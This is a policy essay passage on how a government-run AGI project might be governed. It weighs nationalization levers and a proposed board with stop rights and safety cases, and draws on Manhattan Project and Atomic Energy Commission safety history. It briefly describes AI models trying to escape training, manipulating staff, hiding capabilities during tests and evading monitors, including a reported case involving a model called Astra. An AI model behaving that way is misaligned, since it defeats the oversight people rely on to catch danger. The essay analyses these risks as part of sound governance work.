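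A state AI project need not be reckless. The US Navy's reactor programme kept strict safety discipline during the Cold War despite secrecy and military rivalry. A government can also negotiate with a rival country in a way no company can. Harris and Harris want the state project to develop tamper-proof checks on AI chips, so that rivals could verify compliance with an agreement without trusting each other.

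## The case that the design of the project decides the outcome

Some writers on government control think that ownership matters less than the rules a project starts with. A government project could silence its safety staff if it is badly designed, or give them more power than they have at any private lab if it is designed well. This view draws mostly on two works, neither of which recommends a government takeover. One explains how government control is likely to arrive, and the other sets out rules for a project that already exists.

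### Control that arrives lever by lever

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, Cheng and Katzke argued that a sudden, Manhattan Project-style takeover was unlikely. Frontier AI already had more than a trillion dollars of private funding, some labs were closely integrated with their parent companies, and seizing them would start an enormous legal fight. They argued that the government could get most of what it wanted with milder tools.

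Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen groups of these tools, which they called levers, and most groups range from mild to severe. To limit development, for example, officials might first require reports on large training runs, then require approval for them, and in an extreme case ban them. Officials would use several levers at once as new threats appeared, and would take full ownership only as a last resort.

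If government control comes about this way, each lever is a separate chance to write safety terms. An official stationed inside a lab could guard secrets, receive safety reports, or both. A rule that researchers must hold clearances could also provide clearances for outside reviewers. A golden share, which gives a government a veto over a company's major decisions, could let it block the closure of a safety team as well as a sale to foreign buyers. Cheng and Katzke did not endorse any of the levers, but planned further research on how to steer the process towards safety.

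Cheng and Katzke's forecast has held up well so far. The government has not taken over any lab, and Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still demanding a takeover on 30 October 2026. Meanwhile, the government has used many of the levers. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that it owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies. Events have also moved faster than in one of Cheng and Katzke's illustrative scenarios, where Washington draws the labs closely into defence work in late 2029, after a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic already had engineers working inside the National Security Agency by mid-2026.

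There has been less progress in attaching safety terms to each lever of government control. The executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing, and officials improvised the restriction on Fable 5. The Cairo Review suggests that sudden crises may do more than new laws to extend government control, which would leave little time to draft safety provisions. The government can also change terms in its own favor. Axios notes that the government often took its stakes in return for federal money that was originally meant to come without ownership conditions.

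### How an engineer's warning would stop a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the United States has already put AGI development into a single project under direct government control. She draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance to propose seven features to make the project less dangerous: reporting rules, emergency pauses, a board with legal powers, auditors and risk monitors, a division that watches rival countries, research on verifying treaties, and a plan for automated research.

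Suppose a junior engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment. The rules let her have the training run stopped immediately, without first persuading a manager. She contacts the one senior colleague whose turn it is to be on duty, who halts the run. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.

The engineer then has to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, in a report to the compliance and risk monitoring teams. If the threat looks credible, the report goes to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. The longer the halt lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it. If nobody below the board settles the matter, the board decides.

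Before training can resume, the technical teams must present a safety case to the board, including plans for emergencies that might arise once staff start using the model. A supermajority of the board must then vote to go ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how large the supermajority should be, but if a board of five needed four votes, two members could keep training paused. At OpenAI, company leaders can reject the advice of the internal safety group.

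One of her precedents is Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. False alarms are a greater risk for an AI project, because a hostile insider could use them for sabotage. She considers a weaker rule under which staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would quickly review the request. She still thinks the safest policy is to let anyone stop a run, because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours. To limit sabotage, any stop longer than an hour would need senior approval.

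Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list, and whenever effective compute grew by a set amount. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. With these rules, the project would not rely only on alert engineers. Teams would have to report a capability well before it became dangerous enough to require a pause, so that leaders had time to act. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying CRITIC, a system that has sent the president intelligence about immediate threats since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

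### Four checkpoints and a board

Even if nobody raised an alarm, the technical teams would need the board's permission at four points in a model's development:

1. before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data;
2. after pre-training and before post-training, which improves the model's skills and adds safety features;
3. before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research;
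4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

Each checkpoint requires a safety case and a supermajority vote. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the checkpoints this early because a powerful model could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, and because it might behave well in tests while hiding its abilities or aims. A check just before public release could come too late, and a secret project might never release its models.

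Civilians would lead the board, which would get its powers from an act of Congress. It could approve or refuse training runs above each new compute threshold and the use of models for particular kinds of research. It could demand reports and would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the project's own contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit its authority to technical safety, so that a few experts would not decide how the country used its AI or negotiated with rivals. She concedes that the boundary is blurred, since fear of falling behind China could affect how much technical risk the members would accept.

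Two teams inside the project would give the board independent information. Auditors would look for weaknesses in the safety methods themselves, possibly under a special inspector general like the one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Risk monitors would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not help manage the risk. In 1983 the National Research Council, in a report mainly about hazardous chemicals, warned against blurring the line between measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it. It did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might stop sharing information. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify separate teams, which would meet often to keep information flowing. The monitors' estimates would still be rough, because there is no established method for forecasting AI catastrophes.

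The division watching rival countries would be separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. The division would prepare for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of a model or an attempted coup by people inside the project. If the United States paused because of a serious danger, the plan would be to tell China, show it evidence if possible and seek a treaty. Each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, so researchers at an Energy Department laboratory would develop verification tools, including controls built into AI chips. The researchers could work under looser security and with foreign colleagues, because their tools would reveal little about the models.

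The plan for automated research covers AI systems that speed up AI development. If these systems made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours for oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up and board-approved red lines on how much authority AI systems can have.

### Who would control the board

The scheme depends on who sits on the board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the appointment rules of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. That board has up to five members, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety.

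Expertise in catastrophic AI risk is harder to define. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against relying on a candidate's machine learning publications, citing a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. She would look for candidates at CAISI, METR and similar organizations. But in the survey, familiarity with those concepts also strongly predicted how people judged the danger. The legal definition of an expert could therefore largely determine how the board voted, and a president who thought the danger was exaggerated would want a different definition.

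The president might also try to fire members who voted the wrong way. This became much easier on 29 June 2026, nine months after Hastings-Woodhouse published her proposal, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any commission that wields executive power from dismissal. The Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would lack. The National Law Review reports that the dissent listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt. That commission is the closest existing model for the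 binding powers Hastings-Woodhouse has in mind.

The ruling leaves some room for argument. The Court did not fully define executive power. Its examples were agencies that act against private parties, while this board would rule on the government's own project. But the Court reasoned that all executive power belongs to the president, so a board able to stop a presidential project would be an obvious target.

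Firing the objectors might not restart the project, however. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. Suppose the law required four votes in favour, however many seats were filled. A president who fired two objectors from a board of five would have three members left, too few to approve anything, and would need the Senate to confirm replacements. But if the law let training continue unless the board objected, an empty board could not stop it.

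These rules would give the Senate a say, but a Senate friendly to the president could quickly confirm more compliant members. A limit on how many members can come from one party also offers little protection on its own. The National Law Review notes that after the president's dismissals, the Federal Trade Commission had only two of its five commissioners, both from his party.

### Whether anyone could write the safety case

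Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. American regulators expect reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the chance of losing control of a model. She would still apply a strict standard, and concludes that pauses are likely. Taken literally, her rules could stop an ambitious training run before it began.

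A board under pressure might accept a weak safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic way to approve what people already want to do. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation without much of the method behind it. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduce the risks throughout development, and testing is only one part of the evidence. In safety cases for frontier AI, the argument tends to be that a finished model is safe because its developers could not find anything seriously wrong with it.

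Hastings-Woodhouse's rules partly avoid this fault because the first checkpoint comes while the team can still change its plans. But the rules require a safety case at each stage. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing the argument this way because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They prefer a single safety case that developers keep revising from the start of development until the model is retired.

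Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that needs a favourable vote from the board has a reason to emphasize reassuring results. The auditors and risk monitors could correct for this by giving the board their own findings before it votes.

### Why a government in a hurry might agree

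Hastings-Woodhouse admits that her rules would delay AGI until researchers made breakthroughs in testing and controlling models. A government that founded the project to beat China would have an obvious reason to reject them. She answers that uncontrolled AI would endanger the United States wherever it was built, so the project's leaders should be willing to give up the race if they cannot run it safely. This may not persuade officials who expect China to go ahead regardless. *The Manhattan Trap* showed that such officials might accept a large risk of losing control because they think the alternative is worse.

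Congress may have a better chance of imposing the rules at the beginning. A president who wanted a huge new project would need money and perhaps new legal powers, and Congress could demand a board in return. Congress would have less to bargain with later. In the Federal Trade Commission case, Justice Gorsuch said that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to reduce an agency's powers, because the president would probably veto the bill. Adding limits to an AI project already under presidential control could be just as hard.

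But this opportunity might never come. If government control grows one policy at a time, as Cheng and Katzke predicted, the president could assemble most of a national project from contracts, shareholdings and emergency powers without asking Congress for a founding law. Safety terms are quicker to put in a contract or an executive order than in a statute, but they are also easier to drop from one. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy already lets a board of officials waive any requirement not written into law.

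The claim that design decides the outcome is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame any failure on bad design. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance which rules they expect to hold when a president is impatient and a rival seems close.

### Questions that divide the three positions

Older government programmes provide evidence on several of the disputed points, and recent dealings between the labs and Washington provide some evidence on the rest.

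1. **Does secrecy harm safety work?** Kokotajlo thinks it keeps out the people most likely to find mistakes. Aschenbrenner thinks it protects the lead that gives researchers time to be careful. Hastings-Woodhouse relies on reporting rules and internal critics to bring problems to light.
2. **Can an organization judge the safety of something it is building?** If it cannot, auditors inside the project will not be enough, and the board must be able to withstand pressure from the president.
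3. **Do deadlines do more damage than secrecy?** If so, opening a rushed project to outsiders would help less than giving it more time, and a secret project with a comfortable lead might be fairly safe.
4. **Can a secret organization stay disciplined for years?** A few clear examples would disprove the claim that secrecy always ruins safety work, but an AI project would still have to reproduce whatever made them succeed.
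5. **Would safety researchers stay?** The right to stop a training run is of little use if the people able to recognise the danger have left over pay, security restrictions or principle.
6. **Are reviewers with clearances enough?** Hastings-Woodhouse would give the final vote to a small board, while Kokotajlo wants thousands of outsiders to examine the models.

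## Does secrecy harm safety? The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Supporters of a national AI project often take it as their model. It is also a good test of how secrecy affects safety, because its staff worked under strict secrecy rules with dangers that nobody had handled before. Secrecy nearly caused a fatal accident at one of its plants, and people living near the first bomb test were not warned because of it. But the two scientists who died in the project's best-known laboratory accidents understood the danger very well.

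### What each worker could know

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the project in September 1942. In his memoirs he called compartmentalization the heart of security. His rule was that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where huge plants separated uranium for one type of bomb, most workers never learned what they were making. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, the chemist William Wilcox could call uranium only "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment.

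In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces the Manhattan Project's secrecy to Leo Szilard and other physicists, who began withholding their own papers on nuclear fission before the United States entered the war. The Army made this voluntary restraint compulsory and extended it to the government itself, so that only a handful of congressional leaders knew what they were paying for. Some of the secrecy outlasted its usefulness. A review of Wellerstein's book in Inference recalls that research on controlled fusion was still classified more than a decade after the war. When the United States finally presented this research in Geneva, Soviet scientists had more to teach the Americans than to learn from them.

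Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was only partly compartmentalized. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a regular colloquium where scientific staff heard about the whole project and could discuss each other's problems. Groves disliked this but tolerated it because a fence and mail censorship isolated the entire town. The physicist Edward Condon still found the rules so restrictive that he resigned as Oppenheimer's deputy after a few weeks.

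In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalls that staff worked much better once they knew what their work was for. The Army had sent young recruits to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they solved nine problems in three months. The recruits also devised a quick way to correct errors by recalculating only the affected cards. But Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who had become absorbed in playing with the machines, so better management may explain part of the improvement.

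Openness inside Los Alamos also exposed more secrets to spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, was spying for the Soviet Union, and tighter compartmentalization would have given him less to pass on.

### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

According to Feynman, Los Alamos sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring how much uranium-235, the kind that fuels a bomb, a sample contained, but Oak Ridge kept getting it wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. The Army objected because it wanted to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place. When Segrè finally got in, he saw workers wheeling along a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified, and when they said they would, he asked whether it would explode.

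Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much purified material. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium-235. A much smaller amount in water can therefore go critical, meaning that it sustains a chain reaction, so the Army's calculation did not show that the plant was safe. The uranium would not explode like a bomb, but the radiation could kill people nearby. Feynman puts the necessary amount in water at a hundredth of what dry uranium would need. Modern safety limits suggest closer to a twenty-fifth, with less than a kilogram in solution against about 20 kilograms of metal.

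Oppenheimer told Segrè to note every place at Oak Ridge where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together. Feynman then flew to Oak Ridge with the results and found more danger than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium piled in one room but had missed the boxes on the other side of the wall, which were close enough to add to the reaction.

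The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the engineers safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman thought they could not follow rules they did not understand. He told the colonel, as Oppenheimer had coached him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The engineers set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up.

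Secrecy caused this danger directly, because Los Alamos had the necessary knowledge and a rule kept it from the people handling the uranium. Feynman's story also shows that one officer could relax the rule quickly once a laboratory with enough standing insisted, but a worker at Oak Ridge could not have done the same because he would not have known what to ask for. The story depends on Feynman's memory about thirty years later, and he was a practised storyteller.

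Other plants lacked safety data because nobody had yet made the measurements, so more openness would not have helped. Paxton (1980), in *Historical Perspective of Criticality Safety in the United States*, writes that engineers had to build the plutonium works at Hanford and the gas diffusion plant at Oak Ridge without reliable figures for critical amounts. Measuring those amounts required plutonium and enriched uranium, which the plants had yet to produce. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) reports that material for its experiments did not start reaching Los Alamos until late 1944. Paxton thinks the missing data was not crucial, because the designers of the Hanford plant left generous margins and the uranium gas at Oak Ridge was too thin to go critical.

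Sharing the physics did not end such accidents. In 1958, uranium solution washed into a drum at Oak Ridge and the resulting chain reaction irradiated eight workers. More accidents followed at other American plants over the next six years. Paxton suggests several causes, including outdated equipment, larger stocks of material and a decade of good luck that had made people less careful.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

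In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller told a small group of physicists led by Oppenheimer in Berkeley that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton years later, reported that he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats the remark. Hans Bethe and others soon calculated that the reaction could not spread, and the project went on.

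The best-known version of the calculation is report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they chose the most dangerous assumption. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react far more readily than was likely, and that all the energy released would help heat the air.

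Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin was narrowest at extremely high temperatures, where losses were only about 1.6 times as large as gains. But to heat enough air to such a temperature, a fission bomb would have to consume more than a thousand tonnes of fuel, and the first one contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The three physicists still cautioned that their argument was complex and had little experimental support, which made "further work on the subject highly desirable".

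They finished the report in August 1946, a year after the first test and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the project had relied on earlier, less complete work. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts.

Secrecy did not stop Bethe from challenging Teller, and later calculations supported Bethe's conclusion. The objection to it is that a few people inside the project decided how much risk to accept on behalf of everyone on Earth. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the episode for his book *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that they had put the question to the civilian authorities.

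An outsider questioned the reasoning before the next tests, at Bikini Atoll in 1946. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that an underwater explosion might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the argument for taking even the slightest risk "exceedingly weak" and feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how thin the reasoning was. His letter reached Groves and may have prompted LA-602, though nobody has established this. Bethe published an explanation of why neither air nor water could explode that same month, so the physicists could evidently reassure the public without revealing a bomb design.

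### Two deaths among experts

On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working at Los Alamos with only a guard present. He was stacking heavy bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere to reflect neutrons back into it, and measuring how close it came to a runaway chain reaction. His instruments showed that adding the last brick would start one. As he pulled the brick away, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the stack. He died 28 days later, and the laboratory banned people from doing such experiments alone.

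Nine months later, Louis Slotin used the same sphere to demonstrate the technique to a colleague. He lowered a beryllium shell over it by hand, using a screwdriver blade to hold one edge open. The screwdriver slipped, and people in the room saw a blue flash. Slotin threw the shell off at once, but he had already received several times a fatal dose and died nine days later. Seven other people received smaller doses.

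*Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a report that Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room, wrote a week after the accident. Slotin first said that he did not have the right materials, then remembered some plutonium that Schreiber was testing and offered to do the experiment "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if Slotin was going to do it that fast, but stayed because everyone trusted Slotin's judgement. Schreiber thought that the group had nominally followed the existing rules, and that most of the people present knew enough to object but did not.

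Malenfant puts more blame on the managers. Two earlier experiments had produced larger bursts of radiation than intended, and then Daghlian had died, yet the laboratory still had no effective controls or proper written procedures. This judgement applies the standards of 1996, in the style of a modern incident report, and is not a finding made at the time. But the laboratory's arrangements were weak even in principle, because the group that investigated the precautions other staff needed when handling nuclear material also performed these experiments, and so advised itself on safety.

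Secrecy explains very little of this, because Daghlian and Slotin had all the knowledge they needed. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992) includes a history in which Hugh Paxton blames wartime urgency for the practice of doing such experiments by hand. Urgency can explain why the practice began, but Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and the war had been over for more than eight months when Slotin had his. Habit and confidence better explain why the practice continued.

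After Slotin's accident, the laboratory began conducting critical experiments by remote control instead of by hand. Schreiber doubted that another set of rules would prevent accidents. He wanted several responsible people to see every plan in advance, each able to veto it, and observers assigned to stop anything hazardous. He also thought that anyone who stopped being nervous about the work should move to another job. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to let any engineer halt an AI training run follows the same principle. But nobody spoke up in Slotin's laboratory, which suggests that a right to object does little when everyone trusts the expert in charge.

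### Doctors inside the secret

The Manhattan Project took radiation seriously from the start. In 1942, before the first reactor ran, the radiologist Robert Stone set up a Health Division at the Chicago laboratory. It limited external exposure to 0.1 roentgen a day, the existing standard for people working with X-rays and radium. Workers carried film badges and pocket meters, and a new profession called health physics developed to check the readings.

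Setting a limit for plutonium was harder because nobody had handled it before 1941. The scientists reasoned from radium, which had poisoned women who painted watch dials in the 1920s, and set a limit of five micrograms in the body. They cut this to one microgram in 1945 after further research. Some of their limits look high today. A worker exposed to 0.1 roentgen every working day would receive in a year several times the annual dose now allowed, but the limits reflect what doctors inside and outside the project knew in the 1940s.

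A secret organization could therefore recruit capable safety staff, equip them and let them tighten a limit when the evidence changed, but it relied heavily on research that others had published before the war. Secrecy also protected the doctors from scrutiny, most notoriously when some of them had hospital patients injected with plutonium without informed consent. People living nearby did not get the protection that workers had.

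### Fallout from the Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, the project exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. A month earlier, the physicists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee had warned that radioactive dust from the cloud might fall on inhabited land. The health staff organized teams to follow the dust with radiation meters, and the Army kept more than a hundred soldiers ready to evacuate people. Nobody warned the residents, some of whom lived within about 20 miles of the explosion.

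The cloud drifted north-east. In one canyon, monitors measured about 20 roentgens an hour, so an hour there would expose someone to 200 times the project's daily limit for its workers. The monitors thought the canyon was uninhabited and discovered only the next day that a family lived there. The Army evacuated nobody. It told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded and that gas shells might require moving a few civilians.

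Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, was more candid in private. Five days after the test, he told Groves that the dust had been very dangerous over a strip almost 90 miles long. He recommended holding any similar test at a site where no one lived within 150 miles.

Haste and ignorance contributed to the exposure. Groves wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which left little freedom to wait for better weather. Nobody had measured fallout from an atomic bomb before. But residents kept drinking rainwater from their roofs and milk from their own animals because of secrecy. Telling them to use other supplies for a few weeks could have reduced their doses, even if the Army had given a false reason.

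Secrecy also made the damage harder to measure later. A study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded in 2010 that nobody had adequately assessed the doses people received from contaminated air, food and water. In 2020, researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the test may have caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid. They had to reconstruct what people had eaten and drunk 75 years earlier, so the figure is very uncertain. In 2023, a team led by Sébastien Philippe at Princeton used weather records to model the fallout and found that it had reached 46 states, Canada and Mexico within ten days.

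The first outsider to find some of the fallout from the Trinity test was Julian Webb, a physicist at Kodak. Customers complained in 1945 that the company's new X-ray film had dark spots. Webb traced the spots to radioactive cardboard from a mill in Indiana, more than 1,000 miles from the test, and published his findings in 1949. A Julian Webb also appears on the list of people at Oak Ridge whom Oppenheimer wanted at Feynman's safety briefing. A Kodak subsidiary ran one of the plants there, so he was probably the same man and would have had the advantage of having worked on the project.

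### Objections that stayed inside

Some of the project's scientists objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. In June 1945, a committee in Chicago chaired by the physicist James Franck argued against a surprise attack on Japan, warning that one would help start an arms race. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land first. Compton delivered the report to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, with a covering note on what he thought it had neglected, including the lives that a quick end to the war might save. Stimson may never have read the report.

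That month, a panel of four project leaders (Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) did consider the idea of a demonstration, but replied that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war.

In a petition dated 17 July, Szilard asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Seventy Chicago scientists signed it. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged Teller from circulating an earlier version. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as the security rules required, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after the order to drop the bombs. Truman almost certainly never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the Army told him it was secret.

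Scientists were divided over what to do. In a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory that July, 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Truman might have made the same decision even if he had read every document. But the objectors could not appeal to Congress, the newspapers or even most of their colleagues, and the people running the project controlled how quickly their objections were passed on. They could also expect suspicion. Groves had tried to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien in 1942, but Stimson refused.

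These objections concerned war and diplomacy more than technical safety, where scientists had greater influence. The Army did what Feynman asked at Oak Ridge partly because an accident would have stopped production. Groves had no such reason to delay or abandon the bomb. An AI safety team in a national race might likewise find it easier to win extra monitoring than a long pause.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

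In 1943, hardly anyone outside the secret programmes had the materials to study a chain reaction. AI expertise is already widespread. Thousands of researchers work outside the leading labs, and anyone with enough computing power can examine models that companies have released for download. Engineers who joined a classified AI project would already know about jailbreaks and reward hacking, so they would probably start out better informed than the workers at Oak Ridge did.

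They could still miss dangers that first appeared in a secret model. Suppose one team found that a model could evade its monitors, while another team without clearance for that work was using the same model to write software. The second team would not know about the danger, like the people wheeling uranium solution around the plant. OpenAI published its finding of this kind about Astra, so other developers could look for the same problem in their own models.

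Critics outside a classified AI project would be better informed than Bridgman was, because they could experiment on public models. But their evidence would go out of date as the secret models improved. They might correctly identify a general weakness but be unable to show that it mattered in the system the government used.

The case for keeping general knowledge secret is also weaker than it was in 1943. Rivals can read years of published AI research, hire people who have worked at the labs and study products already on sale. A trained model is different because its weights are a specific object that can be guarded, much as plutonium was. A project could lock up the weights and still let its own staff discuss every safety finding, as Oppenheimer let his staff discuss bomb physics. This arrangement would be harder to organize across several companies and data centres than in one isolated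 town, and the open discussion would let a spy like Fuchs learn more.

The people at risk from a secret AI model could be almost anywhere, unlike the ranchers near Trinity. Hospitals and power companies might protect themselves from a model that was good at breaking into computers, but only if someone told them which weaknesses to fix. The AI project could often warn them without revealing how the model worked, just as the Army could have told families to stop drinking rainwater without mentioning a bomb.

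## Can an agency judge its own programme? The Atomic Energy Commission

In January 1947, the Army handed the Manhattan Project's laboratories, factories and secrets to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. For 28 years the Commission built the country's nuclear weapons and decided how much danger its own work could pose to workers and neighbours. From 1954 it also had to promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Only some of its safety disputes involved military secrets, so comparing them helps to separate the effects of a dual mandate from those of secrecy.

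### Three jobs for one agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made weapons the Commission's main task. The government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that produced it. Everyone who worked for the Commission or its contractors had to pass a security investigation. Five commissioners, appointed by the president, settled policy by majority vote. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of 18 members of Congress, oversaw them, and the law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

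The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work, the Atomic Energy Commission had three roles under the Act: making weapons, promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy and protecting the public from radiation. The last two could easily conflict, because any delay for safety held back an industry that the same commissioners were supposed to build.

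In *Controlling the Atom* (1984), Mazuzan and Walker trace the early conflicts through the agency's files. They were historians employed by the agency's successor, which they say put no limits on their access or conclusions. They found that the licensing staff did no research of their own. The staff got their evidence about a reactor from the company that wanted to build it, the Commission's reactor developers and a committee of outside advisers.

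When Congress considered separating regulation from promotion in 1956, the Commission had serious arguments for keeping them together. Its general counsel, William Mitchell, and its head of licensing, Harold Price, thought that good engineers would not join an agency that only regulated, and that regulators needed daily contact with the people designing reactors. David Toll, who studied the question for the Joint Committee, agreed that the case for a single agency was stronger while the technology was young. Supporters of a single AI project could make a similar argument today, since many of the people best able to test a frontier model work for the lab that built it.

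### The advisers' letter about the Fermi reactor

In January 1956, a company organized by the head of Detroit Edison applied to build a nuclear power station on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The station would use a fast breeder reactor, which makes at least as much fuel as it consumes. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool it. The only American breeder to have produced electricity was a tiny experimental one in Idaho, and part of its core had melted during a test two months earlier.

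The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the Commission's panel of outside experts, reviewed the plan. On 6 June it wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run there safely. It doubted that the Commission's research would provide enough data before the planned opening. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee, told officials privately that members disagreed about how far further experiments would settle the matter. He was about 95 percent confident, while some colleagues were only 50 percent confident. He worried most about the lack of a prototype, because new reactors always produced surprises, and some could be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

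The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee on 28 June that he would attend the groundbreaking in August, though the Commission had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee while asking for more research money. The Commission then refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the letter. It sent one to the Joint Committee and asked the committee to keep it confidential, but the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, had it sent back.

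On 1 August the commissioners voted 3–1 to grant a construction permit, with Murray against. He asked the others to mention in the press release that the vote was split, and they declined. The commission released the letter in October, after three trade unions had challenged the permit.

The Commission had partly addressed its advisers' concerns. The company still needed a separate licence to operate the reactor and had promised many of the experiments the advisers wanted. Their chairman told his colleagues that this was "temporarily a happy solution". But Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety. He said it was making an exception because waiting "might delay a very important program". A regulator with no duty to promote the programme would have had less reason to make that exception.

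The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Five years later, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The plate was a late addition to the design, meant as an extra safety measure, and was the kind of detail Brooks had in mind.

The advisers' letter contained no military secrets. Price and his colleagues wanted to keep it private because they thought outsiders would misread it and advisers would write less frankly for the public. Anderson disagreed, and in 1957 he used the Price-Anderson Act to overrule them. The industry badly wanted the Act, which limited its liability for accidents and provided government cover beyond what private insurers would sell. Anderson added clauses that gave the advisory committee a permanent legal basis, required it to review every power reactor, and made its reports public. The Commission disliked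 these clauses but accepted them to get the insurance.

Congressman Chet Holifield wanted to go further and forbid the Commission to license a reactor if the committee's report was adverse. The House overwhelmingly rejected this, so the public could read the advisers' reports, but the advisers could not block a licence. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed AI board would have a veto, but the public might never see its reasons.

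### An accident study with unwelcome numbers

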